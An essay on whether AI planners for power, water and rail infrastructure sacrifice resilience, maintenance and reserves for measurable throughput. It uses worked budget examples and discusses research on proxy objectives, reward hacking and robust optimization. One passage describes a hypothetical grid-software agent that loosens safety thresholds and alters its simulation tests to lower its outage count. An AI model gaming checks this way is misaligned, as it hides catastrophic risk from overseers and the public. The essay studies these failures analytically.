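# Would AI planners for scarce infrastructure favor measurable throughput over resilience, maintenance and other values?

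## What an AI planner for infrastructure does and what it might neglect

Power companies, water boards and railways must decide what to build, what to repair and whom to serve when there is not enough money, equipment or capacity for everything. An AI planner is an AI system that does part of this work by proposing or deciding how to allocate scarce capacity, money or repair effort. Some grid operators already use AI tools in the studies that precede a new connection. The worry is that such systems will favor what is easy to count over what is hard to count.

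Take an electricity utility with $6 million left in this year's budget and two jobs that cost $6 million each. One is a connection for a new factory, which would add 40 megawatts (MW) of demand served. The other is the replacement of an aging transformer, the device that changes voltage between one part of the grid and another. The new transformer would carry the same power as the old one, so this year's reported output would not move at all. (The figures in this example are invented.)

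A planning program needs an objective function, a formula whose value it tries to make as large or as small as possible. Suppose the utility's engineers choose megawatts connected this year. Let c be 1 if the utility builds the connection and 0 if it does not, and let r be 1 or 0 in the same way for the replacement. The problem is then:

maximize 40c + 0r, subject to 6c + 6r ≤ 6

The inequality is a constraint, a condition that every acceptable plan must meet even if meeting it worsens the objective. Here it keeps the plan within budget. The best plan is c = 1, r = 0, which leaves the old transformer in place.

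The number of megawatts connected is a proxy objective, a measurable stand-in for what people want, which is something like dependable power at a fair price. Anything people value that the proxy leaves out is an omitted attribute, in this case protection against a transformer failure. Suppose the connection is worth $2 million a year to the region and a failure would cost $80 million. If the old transformer has a 4% chance of failing in any year and a new one would have a 0.5% chance, replacement avoids an expected loss of (0.04 − 0.005) × $80 million, or $2.8 million a year, and is the better buy. This holds as long as the old transformer's annual chance of failure is above 3%. At 2%, replacement would save only $1.2 million a year, and the connection would be the better buy.

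So a planner may pick the connection without neglecting anything. The sign of neglect is a choice that doesn't depend on the transformer's condition. The formula above gives the same answer whether the chance of failure is 2%, 4% or 40%.

The engineers could fix this by adding the avoided loss to the objective, or by requiring that any transformer with a failure chance above 3% be taken out of service. The requirement is simpler and harder to trade off against other goals, but it gives the planner no reason to reduce a risk that is already below 3%, even one of 2.9%.

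The effect of scarcity can be measured with a shadow price, which is how much the objective would improve if one more unit of a scarce resource were available. If a long queue of similar connections is waiting, and the utility can build them in small pieces, each extra $1 million buys about 6.7 MW. That is the budget's shadow price, so each $1 million spent on maintenance lowers the proxy by about 6.7 MW. If the queue were empty and money were left over, the shadow price would be zero, and buying the new transformer would not lower the proxy at all. The shadow price rises as money gets tighter, and there is a theorem on when this sort of pressure on omitted attributes leaves people worse off overall.

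### What the records show and what they miss

Throughput is the amount of service delivered per unit of time, such as megawatts connected, tonnes moved or calls answered. It is easy to measure because meters already record it continuously for billing, and managers can see each day's figure the next morning.

Resilience is a system's ability to keep working through a shock and recover from it. Planners can measure it directly only when a shock occurs, and severe shocks are rare. If replacing an old transformer prevents a failure, no log records the day the old one would have burned out. An old transformer with a 4% chance of failing each year has a 66% chance of lasting ten years (0.96^10), so a manager who skipped the replacement would probably look prudent for a decade.

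Slack is capacity, stock or staff that nobody needs on a normal day but that absorbs shocks. It is easy to count but hard to value, because a spare transformer, for example, appears in the records as idle on nearly every day of its life. Grids serve peak demand and often have substantial unused capacity at other times, according to the International Energy Agency's *Electricity 2026* (2026). Some of that capacity could safely serve new customers, and some of it keeps power flowing when a line fails, but a simple utilization figure does not separate the two.

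Deferred maintenance, upkeep that is due but has been postponed, is partly measurable. A utility that inspects its equipment can list the overdue jobs and estimate their cost, but the list is only as accurate as the inspections. Postponing the work also saves money in this year's accounts and moves the cost to a later year, quite possibly under a different manager.

Successful prevention is sometimes recorded. *Unplanned power plant outages fell sharply during 2025/26 winter storms* (Howland, 2026) describes a review of the bitter cold of early 2026 by the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) and the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which oversees the reliability of the continent's high-voltage grid. The two bodies credited better preparation and power transfers between regions with helping operators avoid planned blackouts. This evidence required severe weather,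 earlier winters for comparison, and a formal inquiry. Even then, a count of avoided blackouts doesn't show how close the grid came to having them. During Winter Storm Fern, the system ran "very close to the edge", according to *Five Winters After Uri* (Patel, 2026).

### Three kinds of AI planner

How far this applies to an AI planner depends on where its objective comes from, which varies considerably between designs.

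The most traditional design is a mathematical optimizer that works from learned forecasts. A machine-learning model uses past data to estimate next year's demand in each district and each transformer's chance of failure. A solver then uses those estimates to search for the best plan in a problem like the one above, but with thousands of yes-or-no choices instead of two. People write the objective function, so an outsider can read it and check whether it includes a term for transformer failure. But the plan also depends on the forecasts. If the utility has recorded very few failures of a certain type of transformer, the estimated chance of failure may be much too low, and the solver will then choose a bad plan even if the objective function is sound.

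Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. Developers build a simulator of the network and run the system through many simulated years. The result is a policy, a rule that turns the current state of the network into an action. The developers write the reward, but the simulator and the discount factor matter just as much. If the simulator never produces an ice storm, the policy can't learn from training how useful a spare transformer is in one. The discount factor is a number that shrinks later rewards relative to earlier ones. With a factor of 0.9 a year, a loss ten years away counts for only about 35% of its size. The policy is also usually a neural network, so nobody can read its priorities directly, as they could with 40c + 0r.

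A language-model agent is a large language model, the technology behind chatbots, that takes a series of actions and gets feedback after each one. A utility might give it the budget, the inspection files and the connection requests, and ask for a plan in plain English, without writing an objective function. The agent's goals would then come from the wording of the request, any scores it receives as it works, and its training, first on a huge body of human text and then on examples and ratings of good behavior. The agent might raise the risk from the old transformer without being prompted, because engineering texts are full of warnings about old equipment. But if the utility mentions the connection target four times in its request and the transformer only once, the agent might give them similar emphasis in its plan.

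A planner can also combine these designs. A language-model agent can set up an optimization problem and run a solver on it, in which case the agent chooses the objective function.

### How scarce grid capacity and equipment are

The objective matters mainly because resources are too scarce for the utility to do both jobs. The IEA counts more than 2,500 gigawatts (GW) of renewable, storage and large-consumer projects stalled in connection queues worldwide. New grid infrastructure takes 5 to 15 years to plan, permit and complete, compared with 1 to 3 years for a data center. The agency estimates annual grid investment at $400 billion and thinks it has to rise by about half by 2030.

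Equipment is also scarce. Prices of key grid components nearly doubled in five years. Supply chains for transformers and gas turbines tightened further over the preceding year, according to IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. *Global Transformer Shortage in 2026* (Fazal, 2026) reported that by October 2026 the transformer shortage was raising procurement costs and complicating schedules for renewable energy and transmission projects. In the example, a utility that waits for its transformer to fail has to find another in the same tight market while its customers are without power.

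Much of the new demand comes from data centers. Global Issues' *AI datacentres pose growing threat to electricity systems worldwide* (2026) reported a warning by the UN's economic commission for Europe that in many regions data centers are being built much faster than the grids to supply them. It cited an IEA projection that data centers would use 950 terawatt-hours of electricity a year by 2030, up from 485 in 2025. Kitson's *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030* (2026) reports that the agency's World Energy Outlook of November 2026 puts the 2030 figure at about 1,000. The Outlook lists 93 large AI sites with a projected capacity of around 50 GW, according to Morales's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (2026). That is roughly Britain's peak demand. 东方财富网's *国际能源署：数据中心投资激增或使全球电网不堪重负* (2026), a summary on a Chinese financial news site, says that in some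 of the main growth markets, planned data centers would need more power than today's entire peak demand if developers built all of them. Developers probably won't, so the plans overstate real demand by an unknown amount.

The North American reliability assessments are mixed. NERC found no high-risk regions for summer 2026, though analysts quoted by Larson (2026), in *Why a Calmer Summer Outlook Hasn’t Settled the Capacity Question*, called this a reprieve and not a fix. *Fuel constraints could challenge grid this winter, despite resource improvements* (Walton, 2026) reports that NERC considered the system to be in a better position for the winter of 2026–27, but warned that parts of the Midwest, the Southeast and New England could run short if transmission or pipeline limits coincided with extreme weather. FERC's winter assessment shows that output capacity can grow while slack shrinks. The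 US grid entered the season with more generation than a year earlier but a smaller margin for error, because data center demand had surged, according to The Times Leader's *Federal regulator warns electric grid at risk in winter cold* (2026).

Utility Dive's *Reliability*, a collection of trade press articles, reports that NERC expects summer peak demand to rise by 24% over ten years, mostly because of data centers. In May 2026, NERC issued a Level 3 alert, its highest, after data centers had unexpectedly dropped off the grid or rapidly changed their demand. Connecting a data center can therefore make the rest of the system less stable, which a count of megawatts connected will not show. The collection also notes critics who blame the underlying shortage on outdated planning models rather than a lack of hardware. They say these models are designed around a few peak events a year, though the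 grid is underused most of the time.

The quick remedies raise the measurement problem again, because a planner with gigawatts connected as its objective would choose them whether or not they were the right choice. The IEA estimates that better use of existing grids could make room for 1,200 to 1,600 GW of the advanced projects now waiting. More than half of that would come from non-firm connections, which give customers access sooner but limit their supply or output at certain times. Dynamic line rating, which adjusts a line's permitted load to conditions such as the weather, can add 20–30% to capacity within one or two years at low cost. The agency puts it in the least firm class, meaning that the extra capacity may not be available in bad conditions. New high-voltage lines are in the firmest class, but they cost the most and take seven years or longer. The agency argues that the cheap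 measures can also improve reliability, and they may well be the right choice in many places.

### What "systematically" requires

One bad plan is little evidence that AI planners systematically favor throughput. That claim means that their errors tend to favor throughput, that this tendency appears across settings, and that it is stronger than in human planners given the same task.

To test whether a planner's errors favor throughput, suppose it is given 100 versions of the transformer case, half with a failure chance above the 3% break-even point and half below it. A planner that wrongly builds the connection in 20 of the first 50 cases and wrongly replaces the transformer in 18 of the other 50 makes many errors but shows little bias. One that wrongly builds the connection 20 times but wrongly replaces the transformer only twice leans toward throughput. The same lean would also have to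 appear in water, transport and spare parts as well as power, and under more than one wording of the task, because otherwise a single badly written objective might explain it.

People most often skip the comparison with human engineers. If experienced engineers also score 20 and 2 on those cases, the AI planner has the same failing they do, and no worse. For the comparison to be fair, both need the same budget, files and instructions. Comparing an AI system told to maximize megawatts with an engineer told to use good judgment would mostly test the difference in instructions. The scoring also depends on people agreeing about the $80 million, and in real cases they may not.

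There are four views on what such a test would find. One is that optimization under scarcity sacrifices whatever the objective does not measure, so a more powerful planner would neglect the transformer more than a weak one. Defenders of optimization reply that neglect comes from crude calculation and short horizons, and that a planner able to quantify the risk of rare failures would replace the transformer sooner than people do. A third view blames annual budgets and institutions that reward new construction, which would leave maintenance underfunded whoever or whatever drew up the plan. The fourth is that some things people value in infrastructure, such as fairness between neighborhoods, lose what matters about them when they are written into an objective or a constraint.

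## The view that optimization under scarcity strips out what is not measured

The strongest case for expecting neglect is mathematical. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) modeled a person who wants a machine to improve the world but can describe only part of what they want. The person cares about L attributes of the world and prefers more of each. The machine gets a proxy objective that depends on only a smaller number, J, of those attributes. All the attributes draw on a shared resource, so once it runs out, raising one means lowering another. Each attribute also has a minimum level.

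A utility might care about throughput, upkeep, and reserves such as spare transformers and standby crews. If its AI planner's objective counts only throughput, then L, the number of attributes the utility cares about, is 3, and J, the number its objective counts, is 1.

### Why omitted attributes fall to their floor

By Theorem 1 in the paper, if a planner keeps improving its proxy score and eventually settles on a final plan, that plan leaves every omitted attribute at its minimum.

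The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the final plan leaves upkeep above its floor. The planner could cut upkeep slightly and use the freed share of the common resource to increase throughput. This would raise the proxy, which increases with every unit of throughput and does not fall when upkeep is cut. So a feasible plan with a higher score exists, and the first plan was not final. The same reasoning applies to reserves and anything else the proxy leaves out.

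The proof also applies to well-informed planners. A planner with a perfect model of how transformers age would still cut the maintenance budget to the minimum allowed, unless aging affected the throughput it was measuring.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that this outcome "may not even be suboptimal". If the law already requires as much inspection as anyone thinks worthwhile, a planner that does only the legal minimum does no harm. The damage depends on how low the minimum is and how much people lose as the planner cuts down to it.

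Suppose a utility divides a budget of 100 units among throughput (T), upkeep (M) and reserves (R), and that the true value of the result is √T + √M + √R, so the first units spent on each do more good than later ones. Last year the utility allocated 20 units to throughput and 40 each to upkeep and reserves. An AI planner now starts moving money equally from upkeep and reserves into throughput.

| Throughput | Upkeep | Reserves | True value |
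|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 40 | 40 | 17.1 |
| 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 17.3 |
| 60 | 20 | 20 | 16.7 |
| 80 | 10 | 10 | 15.3 |
| 98 | 1 | 1 | 11.9 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 10.0 |

The planner helps at first, because last year's plan spent too little on throughput. An even split is best, worth 17.3. The region is no worse off than last year until throughput reaches about 48 units. Most of the damage comes at the end, when the last two units add 2% to throughput and take 1.9 off the true value.

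A mediocre planner can look fine in a trial, and a better one with the same objective can do much more harm. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found the same pattern in an example about a content feed. The designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being, but can include only two of these in the proxy objective. As the system optimized the proxy, true utility rose, leveled off and then fell, ending below its starting point for every possible pair.

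### When the loss has no limit

In the budget example the loss stops at 7.3 points, because spending can't go below zero and the formula still gives a network with no upkeep a value of 10. Theorem 2 describes when the loss has no such limit. For any level of true value, however low, fully optimizing the proxy pushes true value below that level if the theorem's condition holds and just one omitted attribute can fall low enough. This is true of every proxy that omits an attribute and of every optimization method.

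The condition is that, for any given amount of value, the set of feasible states worth at least that much must be compact. Loosely, this means that changing the attributes far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that diminishing returns guarantee this under some technical assumptions, mainly that value and resource use are both simple sums over the attributes. They measure returns by "sensitivity", the gain in true value per unit of resource spent on an attribute, and this must fall toward zero as the attribute grows.

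Replacing the square roots with logarithms shows the difference. True value is then ln T + ln M + ln R, and a network with almost no upkeep is close to worthless however much throughput it has. This version meets the theorem's condition if one treats the logarithm of each amount as the attribute. The even split is worth 10.5. If upkeep and reserves can't fall below 1 unit each, maximizing throughput gives 4.6. With a floor of 0.01 it gives −4.6, and with a floor of 0.0001 it gives −13.8. Each further hundredfold drop in the floor lowers true value by about 9.2, while throughput barely changes.

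Which formula better describes a real grid probably depends on the length of time considered. A utility that skips all maintenance for a year still has most of its grid, but after thirty years it may have no working grid, so the logarithmic formula looks more realistic over long periods.

### What scarcity adds

Both theorems assume that one more unit of throughput always raises the proxy score. But real demand can run out. For example, customers might want only 60 units, and the planner would get no credit for more.

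With a budget of 150, the planner spends 60 on throughput and leaves 90 unclaimed. If the utility's engineers divide those 90 units equally between upkeep and reserves, true value is 21.16, close to the maximum of 21.21. With a budget of 60, the planner spends everything on throughput, and true value is 7.7. An even split among throughput, upkeep and reserves would have given 13.4. The planner and its objective are the same in both cases, but only the utility with the smaller budget loses its upkeep. The budget's shadow price is zero above 60 units and positive below.

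Without the cap on demand, the planner would lose 42% of the achievable value at any budget, so a small budget alone does not cause the neglect. The neglect depends on unmet demand for what the proxy counts, and the long connection queues show that electricity grids currently have a lot of it.

The rich utility's good result also depends on someone spending the leftover money well. The planner's score is the same whether the 90 units pay for upkeep, go back to the finance ministry or pay for a new headquarters. An owner who sees 90 unclaimed units may cut next year's budget to 60.

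### Workers with one measured task

Economists reached a similar conclusion about people thirty years earlier. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) considers a worker who uses a machine to produce goods and is also supposed to look after it. The employer can measure output, but nobody can measure how the worker's care affects the machine's value, because used assets are notoriously hard to value.

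The worker has limited attention and finds an hour of production exactly as tiring as an hour of maintenance. Like most people, the worker will do some work without extra pay, and up to that point doesn't mind how the hours are divided. An employer who pays a fixed wage can therefore get a sensible mix by asking for it. But if the employer adds even a small bonus for output, production pays more than maintenance for the same effort, so the worker stops maintaining the machine altogether. If both tasks matter enough to the employer, the best contract has no bonus, even when output is easy to measure.

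Holmstrom and Milgrom found some evidence that fits this in fast food. Franchisees at chains such as McDonald's and Burger King paid royalties of at most 10% of sales, so they kept at least 90% of any extra revenue. Managers of nearly identical company-owned restaurants typically got no explicit bonus on sales or profit. A franchisee also owns the restaurant's long-term value, and so has a reason to look after it that a salaried manager with a sales bonus would lack. Other explanations are possible, but a theory in which people have only one task can't easily explain the contrast in pay.

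The fixed wage is hard to copy in a machine. A salaried worker is willing to follow instructions, but a mathematical optimizer only optimizes the objective it was given and chooses arbitrarily between plans that score equally. A language-model agent that receives written instructions and no running score might be closer to the salaried worker. If so, showing it a running count of megawatts connected could make its plans worse.

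Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the argument to AI agents with a limited budget of effort. The agent can be driven partly by its score and partly by what its designers really want, with a number λ between 0 and 1 giving the score's share. They prove that for any λ above zero, the agent puts no more than the ideal effort into what the evaluation doesn't cover, and the overall result is worse than the ideal.

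This makes neglect a matter of degree. With the budget of 100 and a score that rewards only throughput, at the same weight people give it, their formula implies that at λ = 0.5 the agent spends about 67 units on throughput and 17 on each of the others, for a true value of 16.3. At λ = 0.9 it spends 98 on throughput, and the true value drops to 11.9. The loss at λ = 0.5, where the agent has absorbed half of its designers' intentions, is only about 6% of the best possible value, so a proof that some distortion always exists is compatible with very little harm.

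Wang and Huang also argue that the problem gets worse as agents gain tools, because tools interact. If every pair of tools adds one more thing that can go well or badly, 10 tools give at least 55 aspects of quality and 40 tools give at least 820. A utility that can check only five aspects per tool would cover 50 of the 55, but only 200 of the 820. The argument that coverage falls is convincing. Their claim that harm therefore grows without bound is much less convincing, because their main proposition shows only that a loss exists, not that it rises as coverage falls, and many of the 620 unchecked aspects may hardly matter.

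### Goodhart's law and stronger search

A planner's designers usually choose a proxy because it has gone along with what they wanted in the past. Suppose three utilities have budgets of 60, 100 and 150, and the engineers at each split the money evenly among throughput, upkeep and reserves. The utility with the most throughput also has the most upkeep and reserves, so throughput looks like an excellent measure of a healthy network, but only because richer utilities have more of everything. When a planner maximizes throughput within one fixed budget, more throughput leaves less money for upkeep and reserves, and the correlation reverses.

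This is one form of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking its goal once it becomes a target. The law goes back to a 1975 article on monetary policy by the British economist Charles Goodhart. It was about human institutions, and Theorem 1 would apply equally well to a committee of engineers who single-mindedly maximized megawatts. A conclusion about AI planners in particular requires a reason to think that machines will pursue the measure further than people do.

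In *What failure looks like*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2019) argued that machine learning widens the gap between how well people can pursue goals that are easy to measure and goals that are not. Trial and error is a powerful way to reach any goal that can be measured easily over short periods, and machine learning can try a huge number of strategies. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can test many messages and keep the ones that work. It is harder to learn by trial and error how to help Bob figure out whether he *should* vote for Alice, because no quick result shows which attempts succeeded. The essay draws the same contrast between reducing reported crimes and actually preventing crime. The effect of machine learning adds to the preference for measurable goals that institutions already have.

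The parallel with infrastructure is fairly direct, since a railway's records contain thousands of ordinary days from which a system can learn what moves more freight, but perhaps only two or three severe floods. In *What failure looks like*, people cope for a while by noticing problems and improving the proxies. Eventually the system becomes too complicated for them to correct by reasoning, and it is corrected instead through more trial and error, which is also guided by easily measured goals.

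*Critiquing "What failure looks like"*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, objects that people have had powerful new optimizers before and nothing like this happened. George Dantzig invented the simplex algorithm, the first practical method for large linear planning problems, in the late 1940s. He later used it to plan his own diet and promised to eat whatever it prescribed. The first answer included 500 gallons of vinegar. After he removed vinegar from the list of foods, the next answer called for 200 bouillon cubes a day. After several more rounds, he gave up and followed a common-sense diet.

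The story is good evidence that people don't obey an absurd plan just because a computer produced it. But 500 gallons of vinegar is obviously absurd, whereas postponing one more transformer replacement looks like an ordinary budget decision and may seem like a good one for years. Dantzig could also compare the answer with an ordinary dinner, while few people have a clear idea of how many spare transformers there should be.

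Carl Shulman raised a different doubt in the comments under Christiano's essay. He argued that people with fairly well aligned AI systems will use them to build better ones and to undo things like the maximization of clicks on social media. A utility could likewise ask a second AI system to look for neglected maintenance in the first one's plan. Christiano's median expectation in that discussion was that people would solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe, and his essay describes what happens if they don't.

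One obvious remedy is to measure resilience and include it in the objective. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, give an example of how that could go wrong. They imagine a highly capable coding agent that maintains a power grid's software and is scored partly on the number of outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds, and the outage count falls. It also has to pass periodic simulation tests, so it modifies the simulator. The grid now has few recorded outages but a serious risk of a catastrophic blackout. The example is hypothetical, but the weakness is real, because a count of small failures can fall when protections are disabled as well as when the grid gets safer.

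Their general result is a lower bound on how much information a designer must supply for a fixed objective to be safe when a very capable agent pursues it. The bound is the product of two numbers. The first grows as good outcomes become rarer among those that an arbitrary objective would produce. The second is 1 divided by the chance that a capable agent could bring about a given outcome. It is included because a designer who can't predict which outcomes will be available has to rank a great many.

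Marklund and colleagues suggest that the total could reach millions or billions of terabytes, which no designer could provide, but the figure depends heavily on the inputs. Suppose an outcome counts as safe at 0.5 on a scale where 1 is best, an arbitrary objective yields about 0.01, and a particular outcome is attainable one time in a million. The bound is then about 2.3 million bits, or less than 300 kilobytes, about the size of a short book. It reaches millions of terabytes only if safe outcomes are almost unimaginably rare. That might be true for a superintelligent agent free to rearrange the world, but it seems much less likely for a planner that chooses among repair schedules.

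The same paper has a more encouraging result, called Goldilocks' Law. Under mild conditions, optimizing even a proxy that carries little information can improve on the starting point, as long as the designers limit how hard the agent optimizes it. The budget table shows the same pattern, with gains up to 33 units of throughput and a collapse near 100.

### Proxies that include everything

The faulty proxies discussed so far mostly leave something out. Neth, in a 2026 review of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's work, objected that this focus on omission is too narrow, since a proxy can take account of every attribute and still be much simpler than what people want. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues took up the objection in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) and found a condition under which proxies that depend on every attribute are also catastrophic, meaning that true value falls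 to its lowest possible level as optimizing power grows.

The budget example shows how a milder version can happen. Suppose the utility adds the missing attributes and tells the planner to maximize T + 0.9M + 0.9R. A unit of throughput always scores 1 and a unit of either other attribute always scores 0.9, however much of each the plan already has, so the planner still puts all 100 units into throughput and true value is still 10. This happens because the formula has no diminishing returns. Adding a maintenance term without fixing that may change nothing.

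Cross and colleagues illustrate another of their results with a railway junction, where an agent controls two switches as two trains approach. People rate the four possible settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and, for the one that causes a crash, 0. A training process might guarantee that the agent agrees with people on at least three of the four. The agent could meet that standard but rate the crash at 1.0, and so choose it. Ten switches have 1,024 settings, so even a test that allowed only one disagreement in a thousand could miss such an error.

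The theorem shows that such an agent could pass the test, but not how likely training is to produce one. An error that rates the worst outcome above all the others seems unlikely to arise by chance. The linear formula T + 0.9M + 0.9R is more worrying because engineers routinely write linear objectives.

As a safeguard, the paper recommends designs that limit optimization, such as a quantilizer, which picks at random from the top-scoring options instead of always taking the best one. Suppose a planner ranks every possible split of the 100 units by throughput and picks at random from the top tenth. Throughput is then at least 68 units, and true value averages 14.9, compared with 10 under full optimization. The utility gives up some throughput but keeps more than half of the true value that full optimization would have lost.

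### Where the argument fails

Theorem 1 assumes that a planner can always gain throughput by cutting maintenance. Often it can't, because broken equipment delivers nothing. Suppose measured output is √(T × M), so that it requires both new capacity and maintenance. A planner that maximizes this figure splits the budget equally between the two, even though its objective doesn't mention maintenance. True value is then 14.1, well above 10. Reserves still get nothing, since they add no output on a normal day. Holmstrom and Milgrom found the equivalent for workers. If effort on the measured task makes the unmeasured one easier, their advice reverses and a stronger bonus becomes a good idea.

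This exception covers much routine maintenance. It protects upkeep that affects measured output within the planning period, so how much it protects depends on the length of that period. It doesn't protect spare parts for rare disasters unless the planner's forecasts include those disasters. They would under robust optimization, which chooses the plan that does best in the worst case considered.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two remedies. One is to hold the omitted attributes fixed. If the planner can't touch upkeep or reserves, any gain in a well-chosen proxy is a gain in true value. If the utility starts with last year's split of 20, 40 and 40 and receives 20 more units, the planner can add them only to throughput. That makes 40 each, the best possible use of 120 units. They admit that this is hard to do when the attributes are numerous and partly unknown, though engineers can list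 many of them for infrastructure. But holding attributes fixed also preserves existing neglect. A utility that starts at 80, 10 and 10 would keep its maintenance backlog, and as its equipment aged, a fixed maintenance budget would buy less and less reliability.

Holmstrom and Milgrom advise giving the measurable tasks to one worker and the unmeasurable ones to another, with different pay. For a utility, this would mean separate budgets for connections and maintenance, with a planner for each. Someone would still have to decide how much money goes into each budget.

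Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's other solution is for people to keep changing the objective. At each review, people include the attributes with the highest sensitivity at that moment. With a split of 80, 10 and 10, an extra unit of upkeep is worth nearly three times as much as an extra unit of throughput, so people would tell the planner to work on upkeep and reserves for a while. The paper proves that each step is an improvement if the planner wastes no resources and changes the world slowly compared with the time between reviews. If the planner may waste resources, the only safe choice is to switch it off at once. Combining regular revision with the freeze on omitted attributes reaches the best split.

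A utility seems to have time to correct its planner's objective during construction, since grid projects take many years and it can rewrite the objective every year. It has less time when decisions are quick to make and slow to reverse. A planner can cancel a transformer order or lay off a repair crew in an afternoon, and in the present market the utility might wait a long time to replace either. People also need to know the sensitivities, which for reserves means estimating what a spare transformer would be worth in a future storm.

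## The view that better optimization protects resilience and maintenance

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorems concern attributes that the objective leaves out, and defenders of optimization reply that engineers should include them. On this view, a utility has made a modeling error if its planner passes over the old transformer. A transformer failure has a probability and a cost, so a planner can weigh it against a new connection. Once the failure is in the model, a stronger optimizer should protect the network better than a weak one, because it can compare thousands of small risks at once, which a committee can't do. Engineers have several tools for this, most of them decades old.

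### Minimums and a price on blackouts

The simplest tool is a hard minimum, such as two repair crews on call at all times. If a planner cuts everything unmeasured to the lowest level allowed, as Theorem 1 predicts, it will stop at the minimum people chose. People can set that minimum without estimating how likely a failure is. It should apply to crews or the condition of equipment rather than to spending, because a utility could meet a spending target with work that does little for reliability, such as repainting fences.

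Grid operators already work under a rule of this kind, known as N-1. The system must stay within its safe limits after losing any one of the N components in service. Suppose a substation has three transformers that can carry 40 MW each. A planner that maximizes connected load would connect 120 MW. Under N-1, any two transformers must be able to carry the whole load, so the planner stops at 80 MW. The other 40 MW stays in reserve however long the connection queue grows. But if two transformers fail together, the remaining one can carry only half the load.

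Other models put a price on each megawatt-hour (MWh) that customers want and don't get, often called the value of lost load. The $80 million transformer failure in the earlier example could be 40 MW of demand cut off for 200 hours at $10,000 per MWh. With this price in its objective, the planner replaces the transformer whenever the annual chance of failure is above 3%. At $3,000 per MWh, the same blackout costs only $24 million, and the threshold rises to 8.8%. This is because replacement has to cut the annual chance of failure by 8.3 percentage points to match the $2 million a year that the connection is worth, and a new transformer still has a 0.5% chance of failing. A price, unlike a minimum, gives the planner a reason to keep reducing small risks, but whoever sets the price largely decides how much maintenance gets done.

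### Planning for many possible years

A planner that optimizes only for the most likely year, in which nothing fails, buys no spare transformers. Stochastic programming corrects this by accounting for a range of possible years. Engineers list these scenarios and assign each a probability. They then separate the decisions the planner must make before it knows which scenario will occur, such as buying spares, from those that can wait, such as which customers to reconnect first. The planner minimizes the cost of today's decisions plus the average cost of what follows.

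Suppose a spare transformer costs $2 million a year to own, and each failure without a spare at hand costs $100 million. Out of 100 years, 96 have no failures, three have one failure each, and one has a storm that destroys three transformers.

| Spares | Cost of spares ($ million a year) | Expected outage cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 6 | 0 | 6 |

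The best plan is to buy one spare, even though it will sit idle in 96 years out of 100. If the chance of the storm rose above 2%, the best plan would be to buy three. The planner buys spares only because they cost less than the blackouts would.

Robust optimization, which plans for the worst case, needs a range of possibilities but no probabilities. If the utility has ten transformers and the range allows all of them to fail, the planner buys ten spares for $20 million a year, which few utilities would pay. In *The Price of Robustness* (2004), Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim made the method less extreme by adding a "budget of uncertainty", Γ. The planner protects against any Γ of the uncertain quantities taking their worst values at once. With Γ = 0 it relies entirely on the forecast, and with Γ = 10 it buys all ten spares. With Γ = 1 it buys one, which follows the same logic as N-1.

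The budget can save a lot of money when there are many uncertain quantities. Suppose a grid serves 100 districts, each with a forecast demand of 10 MW that could be wrong by up to 5 MW. Covering the full worst case takes 1,500 MW. With a budget of Γ = 30, the planner needs 1,000 + 30 × 5 = 1,150 MW. Bertsimas and Sim proved that if the errors are independent and equally likely to go either way, the chance that demand exceeds this level is at most exp(−Γ²/2n), where n is the number of uncertain quantities. In this example, that is 1.1%, so 150 MW of slack protects nearly as well as 500 MW if the errors are independent. The bound doesn't apply to a cold front that adds 5 MW in every district, which would raise demand to 1,500 MW.

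### Maintenance and the length of the plan

Maintenance is harder to plan than spares because its costs come years before its benefits. Suppose an asset yields 100 a year when new, and its yield falls by 5 each year without upkeep. Upkeep costs 10 a year and keeps the net yield at 90.

| Years in the plan | Total with neglect | Total with upkeep |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 90 |
| 3 | 285 | 270 |
| 5 | 450 | 450 |
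| 10 | 775 | 900 |
| 20 | 1,050 | 1,800 |

Neglecting maintenance yields more output over any period shorter than five years, the same output at five years, and less after that. Every row uses the same objective, which counts only output, so a planner that looks far enough ahead can choose maintenance even if its objective has no term for it.

Discounting also shortens the planner's horizon, though less obviously. With no end date, the planner chooses upkeep if the discount factor is above two-thirds a year, which any reasonable utility would satisfy. But developers set the factor per simulation step, which may be a month or an hour. With monthly steps, a factor of 0.96 compounds to 0.61 a year and the planner lets the asset decay, even though 0.96 would give the future heavy weight as an annual factor.

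A utility also rarely knows the exact condition of its equipment. Engineers describe this as a partially observable Markov decision process, in which each component's hidden condition worsens at random and inspections reveal it imperfectly. The planner assigns a probability to each possible condition and updates these probabilities after each inspection. Bhustali, Morato and colleagues (2026), in *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning*, simulated a component whose inspections report major damage 80% of the time when it exists and 20% of the time when the component is sound. If the planner starts with a 40% probability of major damage, a report of major damage raises it to 73%, and a report of no damage lowers it to about 14%. The planner would choose different repairs after each report, so the inspection is worth paying for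 even though it delivers no power.

The main obstacle used to be the number of states a system could be in. A system of 20 components with five possible conditions each has nearly 100 trillion, far too many for exact methods. In *Managing engineering systems with large state and action spaces*, Andriotis and Papakonstantinou (2018) instead used reinforcement learning, with a neural network that estimates the long-term value of each choice. Their planner beat well-tuned versions of the usual rules, such as repairing at fixed intervals or once damage passes a threshold. They believed they were the first to apply the technique to this kind of problem.

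### What trained planners do with roads, bridges and bearings

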